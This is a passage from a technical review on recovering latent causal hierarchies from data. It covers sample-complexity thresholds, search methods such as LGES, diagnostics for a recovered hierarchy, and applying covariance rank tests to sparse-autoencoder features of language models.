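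They also give a method that comes close to this minimum for most trees. It builds small trees from *short quartets*, groups of four species that lie close to a given branch, and combines them into a large one. The amount of data it needs depends on the tree's depth, which is the largest number of steps from either end of any internal branch to the nearest species on that side.

For the two-state model, the bound grows as ln n / θ^d, where θ is the weakest correlation across an edge and d is proportional to the depth. Nearly all random trees have a depth of order ln ln n, so a power of ln n positions is enough. In a balanced tree, the depth is about log₂ n, so the bound becomes a power of n. A hierarchy observed only at the bottom, with equally long branches, is therefore the worst case for this method.

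Bounds of this kind give the sample requirement for the hardest tree in a class. As *Hands-on introduction to sequence-length requirements in phylogenetics* explains, a requirement for one particular tree would be meaningless, because an algorithm that always returns that tree needs no data.

### The Kesten–Stigum threshold

A balanced tree is much easier to discover if the search can reconstruct the values of its latent variables. One observed descendant is a poor proxy for a distant ancestor, but the noise in many descendants partly averages out. Whether this makes up for the weaker correlations depends on g.

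Suppose that a search has an estimate of each of two siblings, equal to the true value plus independent noise of variance v. Each sibling is itself g times the parent plus noise of variance 1 − g². To estimate the parent, the search averages the two estimates and divides by g. The noise variance of the result is

(v + 1 − g²) / (2g²).

Averaging halves the noise variance and dividing by g multiplies it by 1/g², so each level multiplies the variance of old noise by 1/(2g²). If 2g² is greater than 1, old noise shrinks and the total variance approaches (1 − g²)/(2g² − 1). For g = 0.9, that limit is 0.31, and the estimate keeps a correlation of about 0.87 with the true value however deep the tree is. If 2g² is less than 1, old noise grows and the total variance has no limit. For g = 0.7, it is 0.52 after one level, 1.05 after two and 1.59 after three.

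The boundary, 2g² = 1 or g ≈ 0.707, is the *Kesten–Stigum threshold*. With d children per latent variable, the condition becomes dg² > 1. The threshold for g falls to about 0.58 with three children and 0.32 with ten.

The next table compares three ways of pairing V1 to V4. Each cell gives the number of samples needed for g = 0.9, then for g = 0.7.

| Levels | One descendant each | All descendants in the block | Sum of each group of descendants |
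|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 / 72 | 39 / 72 | 39 / 72 |
| 3 | 110 / 410 | 140 / 410 | 70 / 210 |
| 4 | 250 / 1,900 | 350 / 1,600 | 94 / 410 |
| 10 | 7,400 / 11 million | 31,000 / 790,000 | 140 / 3,400 |

The middle column applies to a hierarchy search that enters every descendant into the rank test as a separate variable. The block contains the same signal as the sums, but with ten levels the test has more than 260,000 degrees of freedom instead of one. The required sample then grows roughly in proportion to the number of observed variables, even for g = 0.9. A search benefits from the threshold only if it reduces each cluster to one score.

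Equal weights are right in this example only because all the edges are equal. Mossel, Roch and Sly (2011), in *Robust estimation of latent tree graphical models*, show how to proceed when the edges differ and their strengths are unknown. Their algorithm builds a balanced binary tree one level at a time:

1. Pair the variables on the current level with quartet tests, using the reconstructed values.
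2. Estimate the strength of each new edge.
3. Estimate each new parent as a weighted sum of its children, with weights that keep the noise low.
4. Measure how far earlier errors have shifted the scale of the estimates, and correct the next weights for it.
5. Move up one level, and use a new block of samples.

Step 4 prevents small errors in the edge strengths from accumulating. Using new samples at every level keeps the data for each test independent of earlier choices. For normal variables, if all edge correlations are at least a fixed distance above 0.707 and below 1, each level needs a number of samples proportional to ln n. There are log₂ n levels, so the total is proportional to (ln n)².

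The proof of the guarantee assumes that the groupings at all lower levels are correct and shows that the next level is then correct with high probability. Bottom-up construction works above the threshold because a first mistake is unlikely, not because the algorithm recovers from mistakes.

Below the threshold, the number of samples that any method needs grows at least as fast as a power of n. The proof compares two trees that differ only in how V1 to V4 pair up, and assumes the algorithm already knows everything below these four nodes. In a single sample, the difference between the two distributions is at most of order (2g²)^h. Choosing reliably between the trees therefore takes at least on the order of (2g²)^(−h) samples, which is a power of n. For g = 0.5, this lower bound is proportional to n.

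The threshold is sharp only in very deep trees, so at realistic depths the number of samples needed rises gradually as g falls past it. In a ten-level tree with summed descendants, the pairing test needs about 2,000 samples at g = 0.72 and 3,400 at g = 0.70, on either side of the threshold, and 33 million at g = 0.5.

The first proofs were for variables with two states. Mossel proved in *Phase transitions in Phylogeny* that a number of samples proportional to ln n is enough for balanced trees above the same threshold, as Mike Steel had conjectured, and that a power of n is necessary below it. Daskalakis, Mossel and Roch extended the ln n result to unbalanced trees in *Evolutionary Trees and the Ising Model on the Bethe Lattice*, assuming that all edge lengths are multiples of a small unit.

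Both proofs reconstruct ancestors by recursive majority vote. Each vote spans a few levels and estimates an ancestor's state with an error rate no higher than that of the estimates it combines, so the error stays bounded over any number of levels. This method doesn't require knowing the edge strengths. A single majority vote over all the descendants can fail when the edge strengths differ.

*Phase transition in the sample complexity of likelihood-based phylogeny inference* (2015) shows that maximum likelihood, which chooses the tree that makes the data most probable, also needs only on the order of ln n samples if the edges are strong enough. *On the inference of large phylogenies with long branches* (2010) proves that, for some models with more than two states, on the order of ln n samples suffice even somewhat below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, because weighted sums are not the best way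 to reconstruct ancestors in those models. Weighted sums are the best way to do so for normal variables, so the threshold applies to every method in that case.

### Several latent parents and multiple paths

Some of these results cover variables with several latent parents, provided that the parents always act as a group. Anandkumar and colleagues, and Zhang and Tan, allow each node in the tree to be a vector of k latent variables and replace correlations with products of singular values. The vectors must still form a tree, and every edge must transmit all k dimensions.

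Each observed point must also be a vector with at least k components, because the covariance between two single numbers has rank at most 1. In a hierarchy where single observed variables have two latent parents, a researcher would first have to combine variables with the same parents into vectors, but finding those groups is part of the search's purpose.

Multiple paths are a more serious obstacle because they make the correlation between two variables a sum over paths. Its logarithm no longer adds up like a distance, and the terms can cancel. The threshold argument also fails, since it requires the noise in two siblings' estimates to be independent. If the noise had a correlation of 0.5 at every level, for example because the siblings shared a second parent, averaging would remove only a quarter of its variance, and g would have to exceed 0.87 instead of 0.71 for the noise to stay bounded.

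The number of samples needed in any graph is still roughly a constant divided by ρ*², where ρ* is the smallest canonical correlation that the search must detect. We can calculate how ρ* shrinks with depth in a tree, but in a graph with many paths it depends on all the coefficients together.

Three finite-sample results from 2026 go beyond the classic tree theorems, but none of them covers such a hierarchy when the only data are passive observations:

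- Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, give explicit guarantees for recovering a graph of latent variables along with the way these produce the observed data. They need data from several environments in which interventions have changed some of the latent variables. The number of interventions grows only logarithmically, each can affect several variables, and the researcher doesn't have to know which ones.
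- *Provable Guarantees and Efficient Learning of Structural Equation Models with Latent Confounders* (2026) guarantees the recovery of edges between observed variables that also have latent causes. It assumes that the data have a sparse part and a low-rank part, and it leaves edges among latent variables, and from latent to observed ones, to future work.
- *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) analyzes data from a random grammar in which each symbol expands into several symbols on the level below, according to one of m equally likely rules. If a model learns by predicting the observed symbols, the required sample is of order v·m^(L+1) for L levels and v symbols per level, so each level multiplies it by m. Learning from reconstructed latent symbols takes fewer samples, because the path to the next level is shorter. The data still come from a tree.

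## Reducing and detecting errors in a recovered hierarchy

A hierarchy search can fail even with a well-calibrated test and a large sample, because it makes many decisions and rarely revisits them. Some newer methods change how it makes these decisions, and others return a warning instead of a graph. Researchers can also check a finished graph from any method.

### Deleting edges while the likelihood holds

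In October 2025, Dong and colleagues proposed latent greedy equivalence search (LGES), which scores whole graphs instead of testing one covariance block at a time. A graph's score is the highest likelihood that it can give the data with any choice of coefficients and noise variances. Adding edges never lowers this score, so LGES starts with too many edges and deletes those it can do without:

1. Start with half as many latent variables as observed ones. Connect all the latent variables to one another, and make each of them a parent of every observed variable.
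2. For each group of k + 1 observed variables, starting with k = 1, delete the edges from all but k of the latent variables and refit the graph. Mark the group if the log-likelihood per sample falls by no more than a tolerance δ.
3. Merge marked groups that overlap, and give each resulting cluster its own set of k latent parents. Raise k and repeat with the observed variables that are left. (At each k, the search also checks whether any of these are children of latent variables that it has already found.)
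4. Discard the unused latent variables. Then delete edges between the latent sets, always choosing the deletion that costs the least likelihood, until every further deletion would cost more than δ.

With unlimited data, LGES finds the correct Markov equivalence class if the model is linear, a version of faithfulness holds, and the graph is a *generalized N factor model*. In such a graph, observed variables have no children, and the latent variables are grouped into sets whose members share all their latent neighbors and have no edges among themselves. Each set of m latent variables has at least 2m observed pure children.

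The requirement for observed children excludes most hierarchies. In the running example, L0 has only latent children, so LGES can't find it. Its best possible output has the four correct clusters and an edge between every pair of latents from L1 to L4. LGES can improve the bottom clusters, but a researcher needs another method for the levels above them.

### Does a score stop errors from spreading?

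Dong and colleagues give two reasons why a score should suffer less from error propagation. A single comparison of scores can check several constraints at once, so the search needs fewer steps. It also doesn't use p-values, which can be inaccurate in small samples. (They exempt some permutation tests from this criticism.)

The tolerance in LGES still works like a critical value. Dong and colleagues set it to δ = 0.25 · ln N / N, which corresponds to a critical value of 0.5 · ln N on the scale of the rank test statistic T, also a likelihood ratio. For a deletion that removes one free parameter, this implies a significance level of about 13% at N = 100, 6% at N = 1,000 and 3% at N = 10,000. Part of LGES's advantage in small samples may come from its high significance level, which suits them, rather than from its score. Running the rank search at 13% as well would make the comparison fairer.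 Rounded answers and shared heavy tails can also inflate the likelihood losses, as they inflate T.

The tolerance δ is the same however many parameters a deletion removes. Each parameter removed normally lowers the total log-likelihood by about half a unit through chance alone, so the tolerance is stricter for larger deletions. The BIC score avoids this problem because its penalty grows with the number of parameters. In the simulations, however, the exact tolerance mattered little. The F1 score stayed between 0.78 and 0.82 as δ rose from 0.0005 to 0.01.

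The argument about fewer steps is right in principle. In the hard version of the running example, with a = 0.4 and g = 0.9, a likelihood ratio test of whether X1 to X6 have one parent or two needs about 2,500 samples for 80% power. Testing the single pair {X1, X4} against the other ten variables needs about 6,600.

LGES doesn't use this advantage when it builds clusters. In its first round it scores every pair of observed variables, which takes 66 comparisons in the running example, the same number as the rank search. It then merges overlapping pairs without scoring the merged cluster, so one wrong pass among the nine mixed pairs is still enough to join two families. Scoring each merged cluster before accepting it would be a simple addition.

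LGES also can't undo a wrong deletion, because no step adds an edge back. Its correctness proof requires the current graph to contain every true edge at all times. Each deletion is compared with the current graph instead of the starting one, so small losses can add up even if each is within the tolerance. Comparing the final graph with the starting graph would reveal the accumulated loss.

Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025), in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery*, combine both approaches. They use a score search to choose which independence tests to run, so fewer tests can go wrong.

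### How LGES performed

Dong and colleagues tested LGES on the same simulated 20-variable graphs in which the rank-based RLCD did poorly with small samples. All 20 graphs satisfied LGES's structural assumption. The table shows the full F1 scores for the edges, ignoring direction, and includes FOFC, which allows only one latent parent per cluster.

| N | LGES | RLCD | FOFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
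| 200 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

LGES scored almost twice as high as RLCD with 100 samples, but only 0.06 higher with 1,000. FOFC also relies on tests and nearly matched LGES's score with 100 samples, which is evidence against weak tests as the explanation for the small-sample gap. Both FOFC and LGES were about 21 edge changes from the true graph. FOFC improved little with more data, presumably because many of the true graphs had clusters with several parents. Its simpler search may have helped it when data were scarce.

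LGES also did well when the data violated its model. With uniform instead of normal noise, it scored 0.57 at N = 100 and 0.79 at N = 1,000, against 0.35 and 0.75 for RLCD. In a nonlinear version, which multiplied negative values by 0.8, LGES scored 0.71 at N = 1,000 and the next-best method scored 0.65. Both violations are mild, however, and the coefficients were strong, drawn from between −5 and 5 with noise variances of at most 1, so the results may not carry over to noisy measurements.

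A comparison with exact search, which scores every candidate graph, shows how much accuracy the greedy shortcut costs. With seven observed variables and 1,000 samples, exact search scored 0.89 and took 1.5 hours, while LGES scored 0.88 in 14 seconds. With eight observed variables, exact search took over 100 hours and LGES 17 seconds. In graphs this small, then, most of the remaining errors come from the data or the scoring rule and not from the greedy search. Nobody can run the same comparison on larger graphs, where a wrong early deletion has more room to do damage. (With 11 observed variables, about 2 × 10¹³ graphs satisfy the assumption.)

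For graphs with 20 variables, LGES took about one minute and RLCD about two.

### Learning all the edges at once

Prashant and colleagues avoid sequential decisions altogether. They treat every possible edge as a probability between 0 and 1 and adjust all the probabilities together while training a neural network to reproduce the data. The network is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder estimates the noise terms behind each sample, and its decoder rebuilds the sample from them by passing signals only along the edges of the current graph. Training minimizes a sum of four terms:

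- the negative of a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which measures how poorly the model fits
- a penalty for dependence among the estimated noise terms
- a penalty on the sum of the edge probabilities, which removes unnecessary edges
- a penalty for any latent variable that has children but fewer than two pure ones

The last penalty needs a formula that training can differentiate. If Mᵢⱼ is 1 when latent variable i is a parent of variable j and 0 otherwise, the number of pure children of i is

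Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · Πₖ≠ᵢ (1 − Mₖⱼ).

The product is 0 if j has another parent, so only pure children count. The formula still works when the entries lie between 0 and 1. The penalty does not apply to latent variables that have lost all their edges, which is how the method learns the number of latent variables.

Unlike LGES, this method allows latent variables without observed children, so it can in principle recover L0. It requires each latent variable to have two pure children and all of its observed descendants to lie the same number of steps below it.

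On four small graphs with nonlinear relations, the new method's average F1 scores were between 0.95 and 0.97, compared with 0.65 to 0.76 for the rank search by Huang and colleagues. On ten random graphs with 7 to 13 variables, the new method averaged 0.94 and the rank search averaged 0.65. The test conditions favor the new method, because the data violate the linearity that the rank search assumes and the graphs satisfy the new method's structural conditions.

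The smallest of these graphs also violates the rank search's structural conditions. It has a root with two latent children, each of which has two observed children. A graph with no root and an arrow between the two latent children would fit the data equally well. The method recovers the root only because it assumes the rule about equal distances, which forbids that arrow.

Optimization can also introduce errors, because training can settle on a graph that no small change improves even though a very different graph would fit better. Prashant and colleagues therefore trained each model from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the method produced a graph with 62 latent variables. The penalty for missing pure children never reached zero, so the graph violates the condition on which the identifiability theorem depends.

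The researcher also has to choose the penalty weights. The edge penalty acts like a significance level, because a larger weight removes more weak edges, but it has no corresponding error rate. Since training uses a lower bound on the likelihood, a graph can score best because its bound is tighter rather than because it fits better. Comparing the graphs from the ten starting points requires no extra training and shows how much the result depends on the starting point, though agreement doesn't rule out a bias that all ten share.

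### Searches that report a failed assumption

Quartet tests can abstain, and equivalence tests can leave pairs undecided, when the data are too weak. The method in *Efficient and Trustworthy Causal Discovery with Latent Variables and Complex Relations* (Li and Liu, 2025) returns no graph at all when a structural assumption fails.

Their algorithm is for linear models with non-normal noise. It assumes that every latent variable has at least two pure children and three neighbors. It first finds latent variables from the bottom up, and then works out the causal order of the remaining variables from the top down. To check whether a variable V is a root, it does the following:

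1. Choose two surrogates for V, and one for each other remaining variable.
2. From each of the other surrogates, subtract the multiple of V's first surrogate that makes the result uncorrelated with V's second surrogate.
3. Test whether each result is fully independent of V's second surrogate. If all of them are, accept V as a root, remove its influence and look for the next root.

If the algorithm has missed a latent variable or given one the wrong pure children, at some point no remaining variable passes as a root, and the algorithm reports an error. Li and Liu prove that the algorithm always reports an error when the assumption about children and neighbors fails, given unlimited data and a graph that meets some weaker conditions.

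On a finite sample, the warning depends on the same kind of independence test used to recover the graph. If the tests have little power, a wrong variable can pass as a root, and no warning appears. If they reject too often, the true root fails and the algorithm may reject a correct graph. With ten variables left, the root has to pass nine tests, and at a 5% level the chance that it fails at least one can be as high as 45%.

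Li and Liu simulated two graphs that violate the assumption, using ten datasets of 10,000 samples for each graph. The algorithm raised an error in eight runs on one graph and seven on the other, while the competing methods always returned a wrong graph. Eight detections in ten runs are compatible with a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. The conditions were also favorable, because the noise was the seventh power of a uniform variable, with an excess kurtosis of about 4.8. On four graphs that satisfy the assumption, the average F1 score at the same sample size was at least 0.99, so false alarms were probably rare.

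Some violations can't be detected from the data. Li and Liu give an example with two latent variables behind three observed ones, where a graph with a single latent variable explains the distribution equally well. The algorithm returns the simpler graph without a warning, however large the sample.

Li, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Recovery of Causal Graph Involving Latent Variables via Homologous Surrogates*, drop the requirement for pure children instead of checking whether it holds. Their method has its own conditions, so a researcher has to decide whether those or the pure-children requirement are more plausible for the data.

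### Fit indices and held-out likelihood

Researchers often judge a finished graph by how well it reproduces the observed covariances. A common index is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA),

√( max(χ² − df, 0) / (df · (N − 1)) ),

where χ² is the likelihood ratio statistic of the graph against an unrestricted covariance matrix and df is the number of constraints that the graph imposes. Lower values are better, and researchers usually accept values below about 0.06.

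Dong and colleagues applied LGES to 25 items from the personality questionnaire, with 19,719 respondents. Its graph had an RMSEA of 0.054, compared with 0.072 for the standard five-factor model. LGES also had the best fit on surveys of teacher burnout and multitasking. But LGES chose its graphs to fit these data, while psychologists had proposed the competing models beforehand. On the multitasking data, the search used all 202 samples, leaving none for an independent check. A model can also have a good fit index and still clearly misfit the data. With 19,719 respondents, an RMSEA of 0.054 means that χ² is almost 60 times its degrees of freedom, so a formal test would overwhelmingly reject the graph.

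A false merge can be very hard to detect with these checks. Suppose a search has put X1 to X6 under one parent in the hard version of the running example, with N = 2,000. The table gives approximate results for four checks.

| Check | Result for the merged graph |
|---|---|
| RMSEA | 0.009 with unlimited data, an excellent fit |
| Chi-square test of overall fit, 5% level | Rejects the graph 21% of the time |
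| Likelihood ratio test of one parent against two, 5% level | Rejects one parent 70% of the time |
| Held-out likelihood, half the data for fitting | Prefers two parents about two-thirds of the time |

RMSEA averages the misfit over all 51 constraints, almost all of which are correct. The direct test of one parent against two measures only that difference, so it has much more power. A researcher can run it for every cluster that matters to the interpretation.

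If the six variables really had one parent, held-out likelihood would also wrongly select two in about a fifth of cases. All these figures are averages over random datasets. They will be worse for datasets in which the search made the mistake, because the same chance correlations that caused the mistake also make the merged graph fit better. Held-out likelihood avoids this only if the search never used the held-out half.

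No measure of fit can distinguish graphs that imply the same constraints. Dong and colleagues point out that without structural assumptions there are infinitely many such graphs, because one can always add a latent variable that does not affect the data.

### Resampling the whole search

A researcher can also repeat the complete search on many resampled datasets and report how often each cluster appears. Labels such as L1 are arbitrary, so the comparison has to identify each latent variable by its observed descendants. Reporting how often each pair of variables shares a cluster also helps, because a cluster that gains or loses one member would otherwise count as completely different. With 20 variables, each search takes one or two minutes, so 100 repetitions take two to three hours.

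The usual bootstrap, which draws rows with replacement, makes true clusters look unstable. Chance correlations in the original sample act like real ones in the resampled data, and resampling adds more noise. For a true constraint, T is then about twice as large as it should be, as in the earlier example with shared heavy tails, and the test rejects far too often. Drawing half of the rows (or half of the groups, if the samples are dependent) without replacement avoids this problem. Each half is an ordinary but smaller sample, so the test's false-rejection rate stays the same but its power falls.

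Low power can make a wrong cluster look more stable. In the hard version of the example, the families of L1 and L2 wrongly merge at least 74% of the time with 2,000 samples and at least 85% of the time with 1,000. A researcher who saw the two families together in 85 of 100 half-samples might take this as strong support for a single trait.

Errors caused by a wrong assumption also recur across resamples. Rounded answers can raise the true rank of a block, so the same siblings keep failing the test. If all the samples passed through the same selection, the same spurious latent variable keeps appearing. Resampling measures only how much the result depends on which samples were drawn. It therefore gives good reason to distrust a cluster that rarely appears, but only weak evidence that a frequent one is correct.

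Rerunning the procedure with the variables and tests in a different order requires no new data. If the result changes, as it can when X4 ends up under L1, some of the test results must contradict each other, and the clusters that differ show where. But many errors, such as a false merge in the first round, appear under every order.

### Planting a known hierarchy

Simulating an entire dataset shows how a search performs on data like the simulation. Planting a few artificial variables in the real table keeps most of the real data's complications:

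1. Choose two latent parents that should count as different, with a known correlation between them, and give each three observed children.
2. Connect their common parent to a weighted sum of real variables, since the model assumes a path between any two variables.
3. Take the children's noise from the real data, for example from what remains of a variable after regression on the others. Shuffle its rows to break any link with the other variables, moving whole groups if the samples are dependent. Round the planted values if the real ones are rounded.
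4. Run the complete search on the combined table and check whether it finds the two planted families and their common parent.
5. Repeat this perhaps 100 times for each of several correlations.

The result is a detection limit for this dataset. If the search usually separates the families when their parents correlate at 0.5 but merges them at 0.8, a cluster in the real data could easily contain two traits that correlate at 0.8. Planting two families under the *same* parent measures the opposite error, because a correct search should put all six variables in one cluster.

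The planted variables fit the method's assumptions better than real ones do. Their relations are linear, they have no unknown parents, and shuffling removes extreme values they might have shared with other variables. Failing to recover them is therefore stronger evidence that the search is unreliable than recovering them is that it is reliable. Planting also changes the tests on the real variables. Adding six variables raises the degrees of freedom for a pair in the running example from 9 to 15, so the researcher should check that the real clusters match those from the original search.

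## Applying the tests to neural network activations

A neural network computes its output in layers, and the numbers each layer produces are its *activations*. For every token (a word or word fragment), a language model produces one list of activations per layer. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, each list has 768 numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites such a list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned set of thousands. The weight on one direction is a *feature*, which fires when it isn't zero. Many features match recognizable patterns, such as legal citations.

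A hierarchy search could use either the raw activations or the features as observed variables. Features at the same layer and token can't cause one another, because the autoencoder computes them all from the same activations. Their correlations come mainly from the text and from earlier layers, which suits a model with latent parents. These parents are latent only in the sense that the researcher left them out of the analysis, since everything inside the network can be measured.

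### What researchers have tried

No published study appears to have run a covariance rank test on the activations of a language or vision model. The closest work applies other causal discovery methods to autoencoder features. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studies Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) uses the language model GPT-2 Medium, and *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses Pythia-160m.

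| | Variables | Samples | Method | Main validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Active features out of 5,120 at each of three noise levels | 10,000 captions | PC algorithm on on/off values | Changing features and regenerating images |
| Meherab and colleagues | 64 of 256 features | 300 prompts per dataset | Linear graph, all edges fitted at once | Effects calculated within the fitted graph |
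| Song and colleagues | 768, 3,072 or 6,144 features | 50 million tokens | Linear effects within and between tokens | Simulations and expected relations in text |

Kong and colleagues treated features from noisier steps as higher levels, so the search only had to connect levels that were already set. Their interventions support this ordering. Switching off the most active feature lowered one measure of similarity to the original image to 0.90 at the noisiest step, but only to 0.999 at the least noisy step. The interventions are much weaker evidence for individual edges, such as one between a cat's face and its eyes. Kong and colleagues report no significance level for the PC algorithm, and the graph became denser when they allowed more features to be active at once.

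The graph for GPT-2 Medium has 4,032 possible edges but is based on only 300 prompts. To measure a feature's causal effect, Meherab and colleagues set it to zero in the fitted equations and added up the predicted changes. They did not run GPT-2 with the feature removed. The features they selected scored 5.7 on average, where 1 means no better than chance, but many of the random features used for comparison had no outgoing edges. The result is therefore weak evidence about GPT-2 itself.

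Song and colleagues checked their method on simulated data with up to 1,024 variables, where the recovered latent variables had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. In legal text, it linked a feature for "appeals" to a later one for "affirmed", as expected. But the method models relations among features and doesn't search for further levels above them. *Tree SAE* (2026) and *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) build a tree or graph into the autoencoder itself instead of testing for one afterwards.

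A network trained on data from an artificial hierarchy is a useful test case because the correct structure is known. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a five-layer language model on 32-token sentences generated from a 63-node binary tree, and used regression to identify which nodes the activations represented. The first two layers matched the lowest levels of the tree, as predicted, while layers three and four matched less cleanly. A researcher could run a hierarchy search on the same activations and compare its output with the tree.

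A rank test could count one node in this tree as 31 latent variables, a problem that also matters for real text. Each node takes one of 32 unordered values, so covariances with it reflect differences among 32 group averages, which can span up to 31 dimensions. With three values, the maximum would be two. With only two values, such as a topic that is either present or absent, the rank is at most one even if the relations are nonlinear, because two averages always lie on a line. For discrete latent variables with more values, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points to tests based on tensors, which are tables with more than two dimensions.

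### One token per document

Nearby tokens have similar activations, so the effective sample size can be far below the number of tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found in two language models that the previous 500 tokens can explain up to 80% of the variance of an activation. Part of this reflects the method, because 500 vectors can reconstruct a good part of even an unrelated vector unless the vectors are very long. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that correlations fade more slowly with distance in the deeper layers of Gemma 2 9B, so token spacing that is wide enough for one layer may be too narrow for a deeper one. Taking one token from each document avoids the problem if the documents aren't near-copies of each other.

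The token should also be at the same position in every document. Lubana and colleagues found that the correlations change with position, and that activations later in a text vary along more dimensions. Mixing two positions with different average activations can add one to the rank of a block. A search would then report a latent variable that is just the position in the text.

The token can act as a hidden common cause in the same way. Two features that both fire on "therefore" are correlated even if they have nothing else in common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features that ranked highest for reasoning in several models. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of them drew more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens.

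A researcher can remove both influences by cutting every document after 199 tokens and appending the same token, such as a line break, as the 200th. Features that respond only to the current token then stay constant and drop out of the analysis. The line break will sometimes fall mid-sentence, so the results may not carry over to ordinary tokens. But appending it is safer than keeping only documents that already have a line break there, which would be a form of selection.

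### Selecting tokens where a feature fires

If a feature fires on 1% of tokens, analyzing only those tokens can create correlations between unrelated variables. Suppose L1 and L2 are independent and normal, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the strength of a feature F. Among the 1% of tokens with the highest values of F, the correlation between L1 and L2 is about −0.29, because if F is high although L1 is low, L2 is probably high.

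The theorem by Dai and colleagues shows what happens to the ranks. For one selection variable, we add it to both sides of the block, count how many variables it takes to separate the two enlarged sides, and subtract one. A variable counts twice if it has to be removed on both sides. In the running example, let F depend on L1 and L2, and keep only the tokens where F fires:

| Block | Rank without selection | Rank with selection |
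|---|---|---|
| Siblings {X1, X2} against all other variables | 1 | 1 |
| {L1, L2} against {L3, L4} | 1 | 1 |
| {L1, L3} against {L2, L4} | 1 | 2 |
| {L1, L4} against {L2, L3} | 1 | 2 |

All four bottom clusters remain intact. Above them, only one way of pairing the latent variables still has rank 1, so the search places L1 and L2 under their own parent. That level doesn't exist, and more data would only make the search more likely to add it.

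The theorem assumes a linear model with normal data and a selection rule that depends on a weighted sum, possibly with added noise. A feature that fires whenever a weighted sum of activations exceeds a threshold fits this rule. Many autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, so whether a feature fires depends on all the other features, and the theorem doesn't apply. It is better to keep all the samples and choose features that fire often.

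### Features that are mostly zero

Samples contain little information about correlations between rare features. If two independent features each fire in 1% of samples, they fire together in only about two of 20,000. Two on/off features that fire at this rate but never together have a correlation of only −0.01, so their mutual exclusion barely shows in a covariance matrix. An on/off feature that fires 1% of the time has a kurtosis of about 98, so the chi-square approximation is risky even with many samples.

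Keeping a fixed number of features active also forces some of their correlations to be negative. *ISBC* (2026) describes a code for text with 16 on/off features, about six of which are active in each document. The average pairwise correlation is −0.048. If exactly six were always active and the features were interchangeable, each correlation would be −1/15, or about −0.067, even if the features had no meaning.

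Such correlations can produce a false cluster. When they are all equal, every block has rank 1, so a rank test gives the same result as it would for children of a single parent. Features for mutually exclusive categories, such as the language of a document, cause the same problem. The signs of the correlations distinguish these false clusters from real ones, because three children of one latent variable can't all be negatively correlated with each other. In larger autoencoders, the effect on each pair's correlation is much smaller, about −0.004 for 256 interchangeable features.

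The tests can use each feature's value before the autoencoder sets the weak ones to zero. This avoids both the zeros and the fixed number, and it gives the data the smooth density that the nonlinear test by Li and colleagues requires. However, these values are sums over the whole activation, so two features with overlapping directions pick up the same unrelated content. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. With 768 dimensions, that is 0.036, and two or three of the 435 pairs among 30 features would overlap by more than 0.1. With 4,096 dimensions, probably none would. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make the resulting correlations larger.

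### Thousands of variables and millions of samples

Testing every group of features in a whole autoencoder is infeasible. According to Prashant and colleagues, the running time of rank-based searches grows at least with the square of the number of variables. RLCD took about two minutes for 20 variables, so even with quadratic growth it would take more than four months for 6,144 features. The tests would also lose power. Testing a pair of features against 3,070 others involves 3,069 degrees of freedom, so detecting the same canonical correlation takes about 25 times as many samples as with one degree of freedom.

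The autoencoder of Song and colleagues computes up to 6,144 features as weighted sums of 768 activations, so some features are exact combinations of others. Any 768 independent features determine all the rest. If they are all on one side of a block, every canonical correlation equals 1, the test statistic is infinite, and the search rejects every pair. Raw activations can also be exact combinations of each other, because many networks subtract the average from each list of activations, which makes the list sum to zero. Features that never vary have undefined correlations, as happened in the correlation matrix of Meherab and colleagues.

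Too many samples are also a problem, because no real network fits the linear model exactly. With 50 million independent samples, a 5% test with one degree of freedom has 80% power to detect a canonical correlation as small as 0.0004, and a very slight curve in how siblings depend on their parent can produce a larger one. Suppose that four siblings each have a correlation of about 0.8 with their parent L1, and that one sibling on each side of the block follows L1 along a curve whose curved part has 1% of the variance of the straight part. The second canonical correlation is then about 0.009. The test would wrongly reject these siblings 80% of the time with roughly 100,000 samples, and almost always with 50 million.

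### What networks make easier

Small sets of features avoid most of these difficulties. A set of thirty is close in size to the 20 or so variables in published simulations, and a researcher can choose features that fire often and overlap little.

New data cost almost nothing, which is rarely true in psychology. A researcher can use new documents for each level of the hierarchy to keep the data for the levels independent, and can repeat the whole study on documents not used in the first search.

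Researchers can also look for a proposed latent variable in the network itself, which they cannot do for a latent personality trait. If the search places five features under one parent, they can average the five and check whether a feature outside the analysis, or a direction in an earlier layer, closely follows that average.

Researchers can then test the proposed parent by intervening to change it and running the rest of the network. This is useful because rank tests often don't determine the direction of an arrow. Kong and colleagues assume that parts such as eyes and ears cause the higher-level concept of a face, reversing the usual hierarchy. In their model, the parts are correlated because the data contain only combinations that form a coherent face. This kind of selection can cause rank tests to wrongly indicate a common parent.

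### A study of 30 features

The following design uses a language model with about 4,000 activations per token. The numbers are based on the assumption that the data are roughly normal, and they should be checked by simulation before the study begins.

1. **Choose the features.** Use 20,000 documents for this step only. Select five features for each of six properties that can occur together, such as legal vocabulary, citations and strong emotion. Each feature should fire in at least 10% of documents on the appended line break, and no two should have directions that overlap by more than 0.05. The choice of properties limits what the study can find, so the result would be a hierarchy of these 30 features, not of everything the model represents.

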